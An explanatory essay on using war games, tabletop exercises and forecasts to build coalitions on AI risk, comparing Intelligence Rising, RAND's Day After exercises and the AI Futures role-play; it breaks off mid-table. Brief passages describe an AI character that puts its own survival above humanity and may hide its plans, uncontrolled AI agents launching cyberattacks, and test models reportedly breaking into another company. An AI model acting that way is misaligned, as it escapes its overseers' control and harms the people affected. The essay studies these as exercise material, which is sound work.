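# Forecasting and war games as tools for building coalitions on AI risk

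## What are these exercises, and how could they help to build a coalition?

War games, tabletop exercises and group forecasts are structured ways of thinking about events that have not happened. The modern war game began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for representing troop movements, and the chief of the general staff recommended their game to the whole army. Other armies copied it, and businesses, emergency services and aid organisations later adopted it. Governments, AI companies and research institutes now run exercises about artificial intelligence to prepare for dangerous developments. Many organisers also hope the exercises will make people with different interests more ready to act together. RAND, an American policy research institute, lists bringing together "different communities of interest" among the uses of its games.

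Whether these exercises can reasonably be expected to help build a coalition depends on whether they describe the world well, whether they change the people who take part, and whether joint action follows. An exercise can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. For example, a badly inaccurate war game could still lead ministers to form a firm alliance against a problem that does not exist.

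### The formats

A scenario is an invented situation for participants to face. For example, criminals might be using a commercial AI model to run large cyberattacks on hospitals and power companies, and ministers must respond. The situation has to be plausible but not necessarily likely.

In a war game, players take roles such as government ministers, the company that makes an AI model, a foreign government and perhaps the attackers. The ministers might order the company to switch the model off. The company might offer to block suspicious accounts instead, while the foreign government secretly steals a copy of the model. Someone then uses rules, dice or judgement to decide the results. This step, called adjudication, creates the situation that the players face on the next turn. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) acknowledges that no definition of a war game is generally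 accepted, and it criticises NATO's for leaving out the players' decisions. Its own working definition says that these decisions affect events and are affected by them. A war game therefore produces a record of the players' decisions and the reasons they gave for them.

A tabletop exercise on the same scenario is mostly discussion. Ministers and officials, often playing themselves, work through the attack while a facilitator feeds in news. They have to settle questions such as who phones the company at three in the morning, which law lets a minister take a model offline, and whether that law reaches a company abroad. After a few hours they have rehearsed a procedure and found some of the gaps in it. Definitions of these exercises vary. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) treats the tabletop exercise as one type of war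 game, longer than a "decision game" of an hour or two and much lighter than a full-scale game, which can take a week to play and a year to plan. Game designers at IDA, an American defence research institute, distinguish war games from exercises with real ships and equipment. The most useful distinction is whether the players' choices change what happens next. They do in a war game, even one as short as RAND's two-turn Day After format, whereas in a pure discussion exercise the next piece of news is the same whatever the ministers said about the last one.

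Forecasters answer questions instead of playing roles. They might be asked how likely it is that, before 2029, an attack run mostly by an AI model will cut off electricity to a million people. They might then be asked how likely this is if governments have the authority to order a model offline within a day, and how likely if they don't. The answers to the last two questions are conditional forecasts, and the difference between them shows roughly how much the forecasters think that authority would reduce the risk. The estimate is rough because governments are more likely to adopt such authority when the attacks are already bad.

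A war game cannot supply those probabilities, because a blackout in the game has happened only once, with those players and that facilitator. According to the Hoover Institution, war games "do not predict what will happen in conflict or crisis"; their value lies in showing why and how an outcome came about. *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* (Schwabe, 1994) likewise says that a good game increases understanding and denies that gaming is a method for finding solutions. A forecast has the opposite weakness, since a probability of 4 per cent does not explain why the minister hesitated.

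### What a game is for

Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, sorted the games that inform policy into four kinds, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. A system exploration game draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. For example, the organisers might put ransomware investigators, grid engineers and model developers in one room and note where their expectations differ. An alternative conditions game changes the circumstances and compares the decisions. Ministers might face the attack once with a model that its maker can switch off, and again with one that anybody can download. An innovation game looks for options outside the status quo, such as a response to the attacks that no existing plan contains. In an evaluation game, the organisers judge the players against a standard, such as whether the ministers stayed within their legal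 powers and warned their allies within a day.

All four exist to collect information. In a teaching game, by contrast, the organisers already know the lesson and want the players to learn it or feel its force. Games can do this well. In an essay on military education, Bartels credits open role-playing games with letting experienced people from different specialties exchange a great deal of information and form trust quickly. But she worries that, because the games are so open, an instructor cannot follow every conversation, and players may come away with a wrong lesson that the game has deeply reinforced.

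A teaching game can mislead when someone cites it as evidence. Suppose an institute wants ministers to see that they lack the power to take a model offline. Its designers write a scenario in which the company refuses to help, the attacks spread every turn and nobody at the table has a legal remedy. The ministers conclude that they need the power. The game taught the intended lesson, but it is very weak evidence that ministers need the power, because the designers built that conclusion into the scenario, which would have ended differently if the company had cooperated.

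Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised in 1966 that game designers should choose one main objective, giving commanders either experience of making decisions or information for making them. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes him with approval but adds that a game built for one purpose usually has some benefit for the other. That seems right, and AI games do mix the two. The designers of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about an AI race, say they want it both to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

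Mixed aims call for safeguards, and repetition is probably the most important. The standard success story is the US Naval War College between the world wars, where officers played out a war with Japan so often that Admiral Nimitz later said only the kamikaze attacks had come as a surprise, though his recollection is not a controlled test. Bartels attributes the innovation there to running games many times over decades, with changed scenarios, roles and rules and a standing research staff, none of which a single afternoon with ministers provides. Other methods can also check a game's findings. An article in War on the Rocks recommends combining games with modelling and live exercises, and planning the follow-up research before the game. The organisers could also write down beforehand which result would count against their own view, and let an outsider analyse the record. Even then, a game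 usually produces a hypothesis. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to generate topics for later analysis, while focused ones tend to generate more specific hypotheses.

### What a coalition needs

A coalition is a group of organisations or states that have different interests but coordinate on a shared goal, with or without a formal agreement. In the cyberattack example, it might consist of three governments, two AI companies and an association of hospitals. To act when the attack comes, its members need a shared description of the problem, working relationships, agreed triggers for action, and commitments that they keep.

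The best-known theory about the shared description starts from uncertainty. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, argued that governments facing a technical problem may not know what their own interests are, and turn to specialists to find out. He called a network of such specialists an epistemic community. Its members share four things:

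- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and how policy would affect it
- standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices directed at the problem

When members of one community advise several governments, those governments can end up with compatible policies. If security specialists in three capitals all trace the attacks to stolen accounts, their governments will probably choose similar remedies.

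Haas wrote that governments in this position need accounts of how a process works and what is likely to follow from an action, not guesses about other people's intentions or the probability of single events. Taken strictly, this is a problem for both forecasting and war games, because forecasts supply probabilities of single events and role-players supply guesses about intentions. On his theory, the valuable part of an exercise would be the explanations, such as the argument over why the attack spread or the forecasters' written reasons.

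The specialists need not agree on everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the international understanding behind nuclear arms control. He found that this community was made up of several factions that had common ground against shared rivals. However, Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most studies of such communities had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, often one case at a time.

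The standard account of policy coalitions is the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) defines a coalition as a group of actors who share "policy core" beliefs, their basic positions on the issue, and who coordinate in more than a trivial way. These beliefs rest on deep values, and people give them up less readily than their secondary beliefs, which are about means. An exercise is therefore most likely to change secondary beliefs. A minister and a chief executive who will never agree on how much freedom AI companies should have might still agree on a hotline.

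Opponents in this framework also suffer from the "devil shift", a tendency to exaggerate each other's power and malice. Having a regulator play the company for a day might counter this, but the conditions for opponents to learn from each other are demanding. Weible and Nohrstedt list a moderate level of conflict, since rivals ignore each other when conflict is low and harden their positions when it is high. The forum should be prestigious enough to make professionals from both sides attend, and professional norms should govern it. Learning should also be easier where good quantitative data exist and where the problem is a natural system, with no adversary. AI-enabled attacks fit that last condition poorly because attackers adapt. Reviews of studies using the framework suggest mixed results on learning between coalitions. They also suggest that learning inside a coalition reinforces its members'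 existing beliefs, so an exercise among allies may only make them more certain.

Relationships matter to coalitions separately from beliefs. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 publications on how advocacy coalitions coordinate. Potential partners first have to find each other, and in a field that crosses several levels of government they may not know who the others are. Brokers whom different sides trust can introduce them. Researchers still disagree about whether trust comes before coordination or grows out of it.

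The coalition still needs a plan, because the attack unfolds over hours and members who begin by debating whether it is serious enough to act on will respond too late. They can settle that in advance by agreeing on a trigger. For example, if two national cyber agencies confirm that the same model attacked hospitals in both countries, the company suspends access within six hours and the governments share their records of the attack. Keeping this promise is harder than drafting it, because a company that suspends its model may lose customers to one that does not. Proposals for holding members to their word include regular meetings, sanctions for defectors and more say for those who contribute more, but Wesche and colleagues judge that the evidence for these is not yet robust. They also report that when resources run short, members tend to favour their own organisation over the coalition.

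### From an exercise to an effect

For an exercise to build a coalition that makes a difference, five things have to happen.

1. The right people attend. They can commit their organisations, and some of them disagree with the organisers. This fails if ministers send junior staff, if opponents stay away, or if the organisers invite their friends.
2. Their beliefs or relationships change. This fails if players read the events through views they already held, or spend the day with colleagues they already knew. They can also change for the worse, by learning something false.
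3. The change lasts. Officials move to other jobs, governments lose elections, and a vivid afternoon fades if nobody follows it up.
4. They act jointly. People can agree and still do nothing together, because the costs fall unevenly, the law forbids it, or each waits for another to go first.
5. The action matters. The coalition may choose a useless remedy or arrive too late. If it takes one company's model offline, the attackers may switch to a model from a country outside the coalition.

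Each link depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. If each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding, an invented figure, all five would hold about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Enthusiastic feedback forms at the end of the day are evidence about the second link but not the later ones. People who never attended can still read about the result, which bypasses the first link. Haas noted that reports that reach the news can themselves be a shock that pushes policymakers to act.

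A British war game from 1905 shows how an exercise might influence policy, and how easily people overstate that influence. Major General Grierson spent five months gaming a German attack on France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34, and Germany won before the British could help. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with new mobilisation plans, joint planning with Belgium and the Entente Cordiale with France. It attributes this influence largely to one of the game's architects, who made sure that Parliament heard the results. But Britain and France signed the Entente in April 1904, before the game. The claim about mobilisation plans is much easier to believe, because the game exposed a specific fault in transport that planners could then fix. More recently, several pandemic exercises anticipated problems that governments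 met in COVID-19, and Dougherty, in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, laments that they became a footnote instead of prompting governments to prepare.

### The rival explanation

Perhaps coalitions come from interests and events, and an exercise only gathers people who already agree. There is good evidence for this. Wesche and colleagues describe how an oil spill off Santa Barbara at the end of the 1960s united coastal residents and environmental groups against offshore drilling, though they had rarely dealt with each other before. Dutch fishermen and environmentalists likewise joined forces when a coastal protection plan threatened fish stocks. In a third case from the same paper, shared beliefs did not produce a coalition, as Swedish actors who widely opposed the expansion of fracking formed only scattered clusters. Partners do not need similar beliefs if the threat is clear enough.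 The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) describes "coalitions of convenience", which form around a specific threat or opportunity and usually dissolve afterwards, although some become lasting alliances.

The theories of learning are largely compatible with this view. Haas accepted that leaders often need a crisis before they seek expert help, and that the distribution of power strongly limits what experts achieve. He also reported a school of thought which holds that leaders defer only to advice that serves ends they already have. Weible and Nohrstedt give four routes to major policy change, none of which is sufficient alone: events outside the policy field, events inside it, learning, and negotiated agreement. Interests also show up inside the games. In a 2024 preprint of their study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players typically formed blocs along national lines.

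This view is weak on how groups come into contact. The Santa Barbara groups had to meet before they could coordinate, but legislation can bring groups together with less harm than a disaster. Wesche and colleagues describe partnerships on fish farming that American lawmakers set up between government bodies and private groups, whose members collaborated despite different beliefs. Collaboration may be harder in AI policy, because fish farming was not very contested and the members shared an interest in developing it.

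Interests and events are the better default explanation for joint action, and crediting an exercise requires evidence. An exercise most plausibly plays a modest role. An attack on hospitals would bring the ministers together whether or not they had ever played a game, but an earlier exercise could affect what they do in the first hours, because they would know whom to call at the company and might have a draft trigger ready. Showing that the exercise made the difference would require comparing participants with similar people who did not attend, but the guest list gives a hint. If everyone on it had been signing the same open letters for years, later joint action is weak evidence that the game helped.

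## How is a war game about AI designed and run?

Before a game, organisers decide whom to invite and choose a purpose, a set of roles, a scenario, limits on what players may do or hide, and a way of deciding what happens as a result. Three games about AI differ greatly in these choices. Intelligence Rising covers a decade-long race between states and companies in an afternoon. RAND's Day After exercises simulate one crisis meeting. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a role-play of very rapid AI progress in which one participant plays the AI.

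### Intelligence Rising

The game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, divide players into four teams: the United States, China, and the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version with eight players, where each country had a president and a defence minister and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab. A session lasts about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a guide from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Shahar Avin conceived the game. Each turn represents two years, and a game often spans ten to fourteen years.

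The teams negotiate, then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the moves together, so no team can wait to see whether a rival keeps a promise before deciding whether to keep its own. Each team has only two policy actions a turn, so a president with five urgent problems will have to neglect some of them. A team can word its actions however it likes, whether to offer a treaty, hack a competitor or start a war. The slides require at least one of the two actions to be public, and the facilitator resolves secret ones in private.

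Four scores limit what a team can achieve. Hard power is military force, soft power covers persuasion and legislation, cyber power covers hacking and defence against it, and the budget buys talent or more power. The team uses these scores to carry out its actions, and the results raise or lower the scores. The facilitator resolves an action by rolling several six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success.

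Besides taking its two actions, each team assigns its AI researchers, counted in units of "talent", to projects on a technology tree. The tree shows which earlier discoveries each new one depends on. In the 2020 version, the facilitator rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. Successful research unlocks cards with rewards. A general language model brings its owner another unit of talent, a product built on it adds to the budget, and automated propaganda adds soft power. A team that does well early can therefore do more research later. Two transformative systems are at the top of the tree, and either can end the game. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), modeled as a single goal-driven agent, and the other is a broad collection of AI services that together could do much the same work.

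The designers revised the rules when the pandemic moved play online. They cut the tree to two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. They added "concerns", harmful side effects of AI that players can try to reduce, and wrote down how the game is won and lost. On the slides, a team wins if it safely develops a transformative system, or if one of its scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops a transformative system without enough safety measures.

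The shared defeat gives rivals a reason to cooperate. But the slides list no way for everyone to win together. This is a strong assumption about AI politics, and it probably makes agreements in the game harder to keep. In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which reflects newer research on how to govern the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with the policy tree out of their study, so their lessons from 43 games concern the older rules.

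### The Day After exercises

RAND's exercises about AGI are much less demanding for players. They last two hours, involve 10 to 16 people and require no preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator chaired the meeting as the National Security Advisor.

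In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss the government's goals, its options and the possible consequences. In the second turn, the expert reports new developments, which usually make the crisis worse. In these four sessions, the players first heard about a huge cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. At the end, the facilitator asked them to reconsider their first response. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it or softened its effects.

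This two-turn game is closer to a discussion exercise than a war game. RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance, so the second briefing does not depend on what players recommended after the first. Groups are easier to compare because they all face nearly the same events (Smith and colleagues made small changes between sessions). However, players never see the consequences of their advice, such as who would have lost electricity after they recommended disconnecting a power grid.

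The light format allows many repetitions, which are hard to get from a game that takes a year to plan. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran one scenario about an AI-generated virus ten times with 119 participants.

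The method is also easy to adapt. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each session playing members of the cabinet. In the first turn, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has backed with public money. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download. Designers call new information that changes the situation an "inject", and this one is well chosen because it takes away an option the ministers had in the first turn, putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer.

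### The AI Futures exercise

Time passes far more slowly in the AI Futures Project's game than in Intelligence Rising. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page for a Montreal session, describes a version that begins in January 2028. An American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Participants play the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months, so a session of three or four hours covers at most two years, about as much as one turn of Intelligence Rising.

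The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and decides how contested actions turn out, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. Players are supposed to act as their characters realistically would, given what those characters know and want.

The most distinctive design choice is to have a player act as the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. He rolled dice to determine his character's values and got an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. A human player has an advantage over a scripted AI because the other players must deal with someone who makes plans and may conceal them. However, a person cannot play a superintelligence well. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be, so a win for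 the human side may be due to the limits of the person playing the AI.

The designers also fixed the speed of progress in advance. In Adler's session, AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Players could then spend the afternoon on what to do instead of arguing about timelines, but the session provides no evidence of whether the forecast is right.

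### Purpose, players and scenario

Avin and colleagues choose a game's purpose first, and that shapes many of the other design choices. When they mainly wanted to try out the method and let people explore questions that interested them, they let players choose their own roles and do whatever they liked. The later rules, which fix roles and resources, suit teaching better. According to CSER, they made sessions more consistent, helped a wider range of people take part fully and required less expertise from the facilitator. But they also reduced variety. A player who thinks that a small country or a chip supplier will be decisive cannot test the idea if the game does not include one.

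Organisers can also misjudge what their audience needs. *The Use of Games in Strategic Foresight* (2021), from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), describes an exercise meant to help EU diplomats face a taboo subject. The diplomats were already willing to discuss it and had only wanted an excuse. The organisers might have learned this from a few conversations beforehand. In some of the early AI role-plays, the facilitator met every player for 15 to 30 minutes before the session. This takes most of a day for a dozen people, but seems well worth the time when the players are ministers.

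The number of players varies widely. The Australian Government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026), which helps organisations rehearse for a problem with AI, recommends three to five people including the facilitator. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes a game called The Endgame with about 40, and Intelligence Rising has had up to 60 at conferences. More players bring more knowledge and more surprises, but each has less to do and the facilitator hears less of what they say.

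More roles also make a game slower. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that four teams can still produce a fairly plausible story because very few companies and governments hold most of the power over AI's development. They accept that other actors matter and recommend a larger war game where possible. Their argument works better for a race to build AI than for a crisis that AI causes. In a cyberattack, a government could not respond without hospitals and power companies, even though they have little power over AI's development.

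A scenario set in the near future lets players use what they already know. RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics, technology and known vulnerabilities are much as they are today unless told otherwise. An official can then draw on real laws and colleagues. But such a short horizon rules out slow changes, such as an industry gradually becoming too powerful to regulate. Intelligence Rising can show those changes, but its players have to guess what the world will be like in ten years. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* advertised a game with a horizon between these two, Science 2030, which covers the next five years of AI for science. The presenters came from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and the charity that now oversees Intelligence Rising.

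Designers disagree about whether players should see the scenario in advance. The Australian guide tells organisations to share some general reading but withhold the scenario until the day, because real crises come without notice. The *STS Scenarios Workshop Facilitation Guide* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), tells them to send the scenario at least a week ahead. The Australian approach is better for finding out how an organisation reacts to surprise, while CISA's suits a discussion of long-term strategy, where first reactions matter less. Busy people may not do the reading, though, and a game that depends on it will go badly if half of them haven't.

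Too little preparation can waste a session, because a game can hardly test strategies that the players have not worked out. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* describes a version of the AI Futures exercise in which 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played four rounds in three hours. One participant thought the players representing animal organisations were "woefully underprepared" and should have worked out a strategy first.

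### Freedom and secrecy

A main reason to give players complete freedom is that they will do things no designer thought of. Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening. This corrects a common fault in role-play, where players always pick the most likely move and make the game far more predictable than the world.

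But free-form games are hard to compare. Avin and colleagues struggled to find patterns across theirs because the scenarios differed so much, and they developed the more structured game partly to address specific questions. A menu of actions makes patterns easier to see, but the menu itself may produce some of them. If a game has a score for military force but none for public trust, players will probably use force more often than they otherwise would.

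Rules borrowed from another game can also distract players from the intended subject. Sentient Futures ran the AI Futures exercise once unchanged to learn how it worked, then ran it with a new scenario about farming, and revised it again before the session with the 19 leaders. The organisers still concluded that next time they would make players direct more of their actions at animals and fewer at the AI race.

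Secret moves let players spy, or cheat on agreements, as real governments do. A treaty in a game without secrecy is too easy to enforce. In *AGI development role playing game*, a simplified variant of Intelligence Rising by someone who had played it, even the groups' goals, resources and weaknesses are secret. The facilitator has to remember what each team knows, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues found harder online, where players talked in parallel video calls and private messages. They also noticed that people were often more engaged and creative in person. Players cannot learn from a deception they never discover, so Avin and colleagues revealed everything hidden as soon as play ended.

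### One turn under two rules

An invented example shows how much a game depends on adjudication. Three teams play a home government, a rival government and an AI company in the home country. Each turn represents six months. The company has a level 2 model, while the rival has only reached level 1. During the negotiation, the home government suggests that each country inspect the other's new models, and the rival sounds interested. Each team then writes down one public action and one secret action.

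| Team | Public action | Secret action |
|---|---|---|
| Home government | Offer the inspection treaty | Draft export controls in case talks fail |
| Rival government | Welcome the treaty | Steal the company's model, using 3 cyber points |
| Company | Publish its safety tests | Guard the model, using 2 cyber points |

The company also has four researchers to assign. It puts three on a level 3 model and one on safety. Each researcher adds one die to a project, which succeeds if any of its dice shows a 5 or 6. The chance of success is therefore 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent, for the new model and 33 per cent for safety. An even split would have given both projects about 56 per cent. The company rolls 2, 4 and 5 for the model and 3 for safety, so it builds the level 3 model but makes no progress on how to control it.

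Next comes the theft. Suppose the game settles it with dice. Each side rolls one die per cyber point, and the theft works if the rival gets more 5s and 6s than the company. The rival can win with one success against none, with two against one or none, or with three against anything:

(12/27 × 4/9) + (6/27 × 8/9) + 1/27 ≈ 0.43

It rolls 2, 5 and 6, which is two successes. The company rolls 1 and 5, which is one, so the rival gets a copy of the company's new level 3 model. The facilitator tells only the rival.

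Suppose the facilitator uses arguments instead. An action starts at 50 per cent, gains ten points for each convincing reason and loses ten for each convincing objection, and it succeeds if the total is at least 50. The rival argues in a private note that its hackers are very experienced. A security specialist helping the facilitator objects that the model's files are enormous, so somebody would notice the transfer, and that the company has just strengthened its security. One reason and two objections bring the total to 40, so the theft fails, and the facilitator announces that the company has caught the intruders.

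The players made the same moves in both versions, but the next turn will be very different. In the first, the home government keeps negotiating with a rival that has secretly caught up, and when this comes out the players may conclude that treaties reward cheating. In the second, the home government and the company share a grievance and a reason to demand strict inspections, and the players may conclude that good security makes treaties possible. Neither result is evidence about how hard it is to steal a real model, because the first depends on the dice and the second on one specialist's opinion.

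Rolling dice to decide outcomes is quick and produces surprises. Players may also accept bad luck more readily than a facilitator's view that their plan was foolish. But somebody has to choose the odds, and putting a number on them can make that choice look more scientific than it was. Facilitators who use their own judgement can deal better with actions that nobody foresaw, and they can give reasons that players can dispute. However, judgement varies from person to person. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that their facilitators differed, for example, over how to resolve the nationalisation of a company or how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be.

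Organisers can leave the decisions to a "white cell", one or more people whose only job in the game is to adjudicate. This helps if players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity, but it takes more staff, and the cell's members will have their own opinions. I would rather organisers write down the odds or the reasons for every major ruling, then replay the turn with the opposite result if there is time. If the home government would offer the treaty again whether the theft succeeded or failed, its decision depends less on the ruling.

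### Notes and reports

If facilitators do not record a game properly, they are soon left with only anecdotes about it. Intelligence Rising's facilitators had a form for describing each session's main events and ranking how prominent eleven themes had been, such as espionage and military threats. They completed it for only 17 of the 43 games. That is understandable after four hours of improvisation, but much of what they learned about the other games therefore comes from memory.

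RAND uses dedicated notetakers, which is better than relying on the facilitator, who is too busy to take notes. They look for the judgements that decided the course of a discussion, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans players thought somebody should have written. Analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several groups and write an after-action report. The notetakers also record needs that players only implied. This captures things people take for granted, but it also lets in the analysts' own views, and a reader of the report cannot easily separate the two. CSER also surveys players before and after the game, which can reveal changes in opinion that a notetaker would miss.

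A game should end with a debrief, so that players can raise objections while they still remember what happened. In the debriefs run by Avin and colleagues, players discussed what had surprised them, judged how well their characters had met their goals, and recorded where they disagreed with how the facilitator had decided the outcomes of actions. An objection from an official such as "our lawyers would never have allowed that" is more useful to the designers than a satisfaction score.

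### Choices that matter for a coalition

Organisers who want to build a coalition have to consider who talks to whom. CISA's guide tells the coordinator to make each group as diverse as possible. Most sessions of Intelligence Rising did not do this, since an existing group arranged 38 of the 43 games for its own members. In one of RAND's four sessions, all 11 players were current or former government officials, while in another, 11 of the 12 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. RAND built its invitation list partly from recommendations by invitees and its own experts, which is convenient but tends to bring in people who know each other.

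It also matters whether the mixing happens within teams or only between them. Three officials from one ministry can play that ministry quickly and accurately, and their clashes with the company's team may expose a real conflict between the two organisations. But players spend much of the session with their own team, so these officials will mostly talk to colleagues. To build relationships, it is probably better to put an official, an engineer from an AI company and a hospital manager on the same team and give them a problem to solve. For *Strategic Information Warfare*, an earlier RAND study that used the Day After method, senior national security officials worked through a crisis with representatives of the telecommunications and information industries.

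People who play their own role bring first-hand knowledge of it and rehearse something they may have to do. Several of RAND's players had held senior posts like the ones they were playing. But people playing their own role may just defend their organisation's position, as they would at any other meeting. To discourage this, RAND asks for "light" role-play, in which players represent the interests of a post without being bound by them or imitating anyone who has held it.

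Playing a rival may correct false beliefs about that rival better than trying to imagine its point of view. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people forecast decisions in a conflict very badly when they only imagined being in someone else's position, while groups that took on the roles and interacted were much more accurate. So a regulator might learn more from an hour playing an AI company's chief executive, with other players pushing back, than from being asked to consider the company's point of view. But a new role may replace one bias with another, since other research that Avin and colleagues cite found that people interpret the same briefing differently depending on their role. The regulator may also play a caricature, which is one more reason to invite opponents. Someone from a real AI company should be in the room to object.

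Opponents are more likely to attend if neither side is the host. The host can be a university or research institute, often with partners. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a one-day event that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, hosted with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The guests came from government, academia and business. A government partner makes it easier to get officials to attend and to act afterwards, but a company that expects regulation may not consider the government neutral. Funding can raise similar doubts. RAND paid for its AGI exercises partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who are well known for funding work on AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but sceptics of AI risk might still prefer a host with other funders, or at least joint hosts.

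Players need to be able to speak freely, so games are usually held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Some hosts go further. At the European Values Center for Security Policy's *Dual-Escalation Crisis Simulation* (2026) in Prague, the organisers excluded the media, allowed no recordings, asked players to put their phones and other devices in a box, and kept participants' names out of the report. For games inside an organisation, the Australian guide recommends opening by telling everyone that the purpose is to find gaps in systems, not to blame anyone. These rules matter because a game is supposed to produce ideas that people would not risk in a normal meeting. According to DGAP, players in the unguarded setting of a game are more willing to explore risky ideas that go against norms and hierarchies.

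When a war game is confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the company really sent a senior person or whether the supposed opponents disagreed about anything. The University of Cambridge's *Strategic Simulations* partly address this. They are played under the Chatham House Rule, but the organisers present their main findings at a public panel the same day. Confidentiality also means that nobody can hold a coalition member to a promise that has no name attached. The best arrangement is probably to keep the play confidential and then, as a separate step, ask participants what they are willing to put their names to.

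The debrief is the time to ask participants what they will do next. The Natural Hazards Center, which studies disasters, has a well-ordered set of questions for a wildfire exercise. It starts with what participants learned about other groups and which of their assumptions someone challenged, and it ends with "What are your action items following this experience?" The answers have to be specific. "Improve communication between government and industry" is too vague, because nobody will notice if it doesn't happen. A better answer would be that the deputy head of the cyber agency and the company's head of security will exchange out-of-hours phone numbers by Friday, and that one will ring the other at three in the morning some time in the following month. Making a list like that takes half an hour and has to happen before people are ready to leave, so the organisers may have to give up the last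 turn of the game.

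## What have exercises about AI produced so far?

Exercises about AI have mostly produced recommendations. Participants work through a crisis and notice what their government cannot do, and the organisers publish a list of things it should build or plan. Joint products are rarer. Two of the clearest came from American government bodies that invited technology companies to exercises. CISA, the US cyber agency, used one to test a draft playbook for AI incidents, and the US Army launched a programme for adopting AI after another. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company. The difficulties players had described can now be compared with that real case.

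### Forty-three AI races

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues grouped the facilitators' recollections into twelve recurring patterns.

Most games turned into races. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety, but often gave it a low priority in their own research. Hacking was widespread, and stealing a rival's model or the methods behind it was among the most common events. Players usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Disruptions to the supply of chips, sometimes caused by a conflict over Taiwan, slowed AI development and made the world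 less stable, but did not end the race.

In these games, governments usually initiated cooperation. The Chinese team could nationalise its companies fairly easily, while the American team found it easier to form partnerships with companies. Otherwise, governments mostly reacted to events, and did so slowly. When teams agreed to slow down and work on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common enough to justify their distrust. Yet good endings almost always required competitors to coordinate.

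The rules explain part of this. With two countries and every company belonging to one of them, players have an obvious line along which to divide. The facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper, acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions. The patterns that the rules don't suggest are more interesting. Even American players, for example, struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The facilitators also found that US elections disrupted long-term plans to reduce AI risk, while the Chinese team was usually more consistent.

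That last pattern may be weak evidence about China, because the Chinese team's moves probably show how people in Western countries expect Beijing to behave. The facilitators ran 21 of the games in the UK, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe and Singapore, and eight online, but none in China.

The players also knew a lot about AI already. In ten games, more than half of them worked on developing or governing it, and in another 15, more than half were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and many of whose members work on AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups:

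| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
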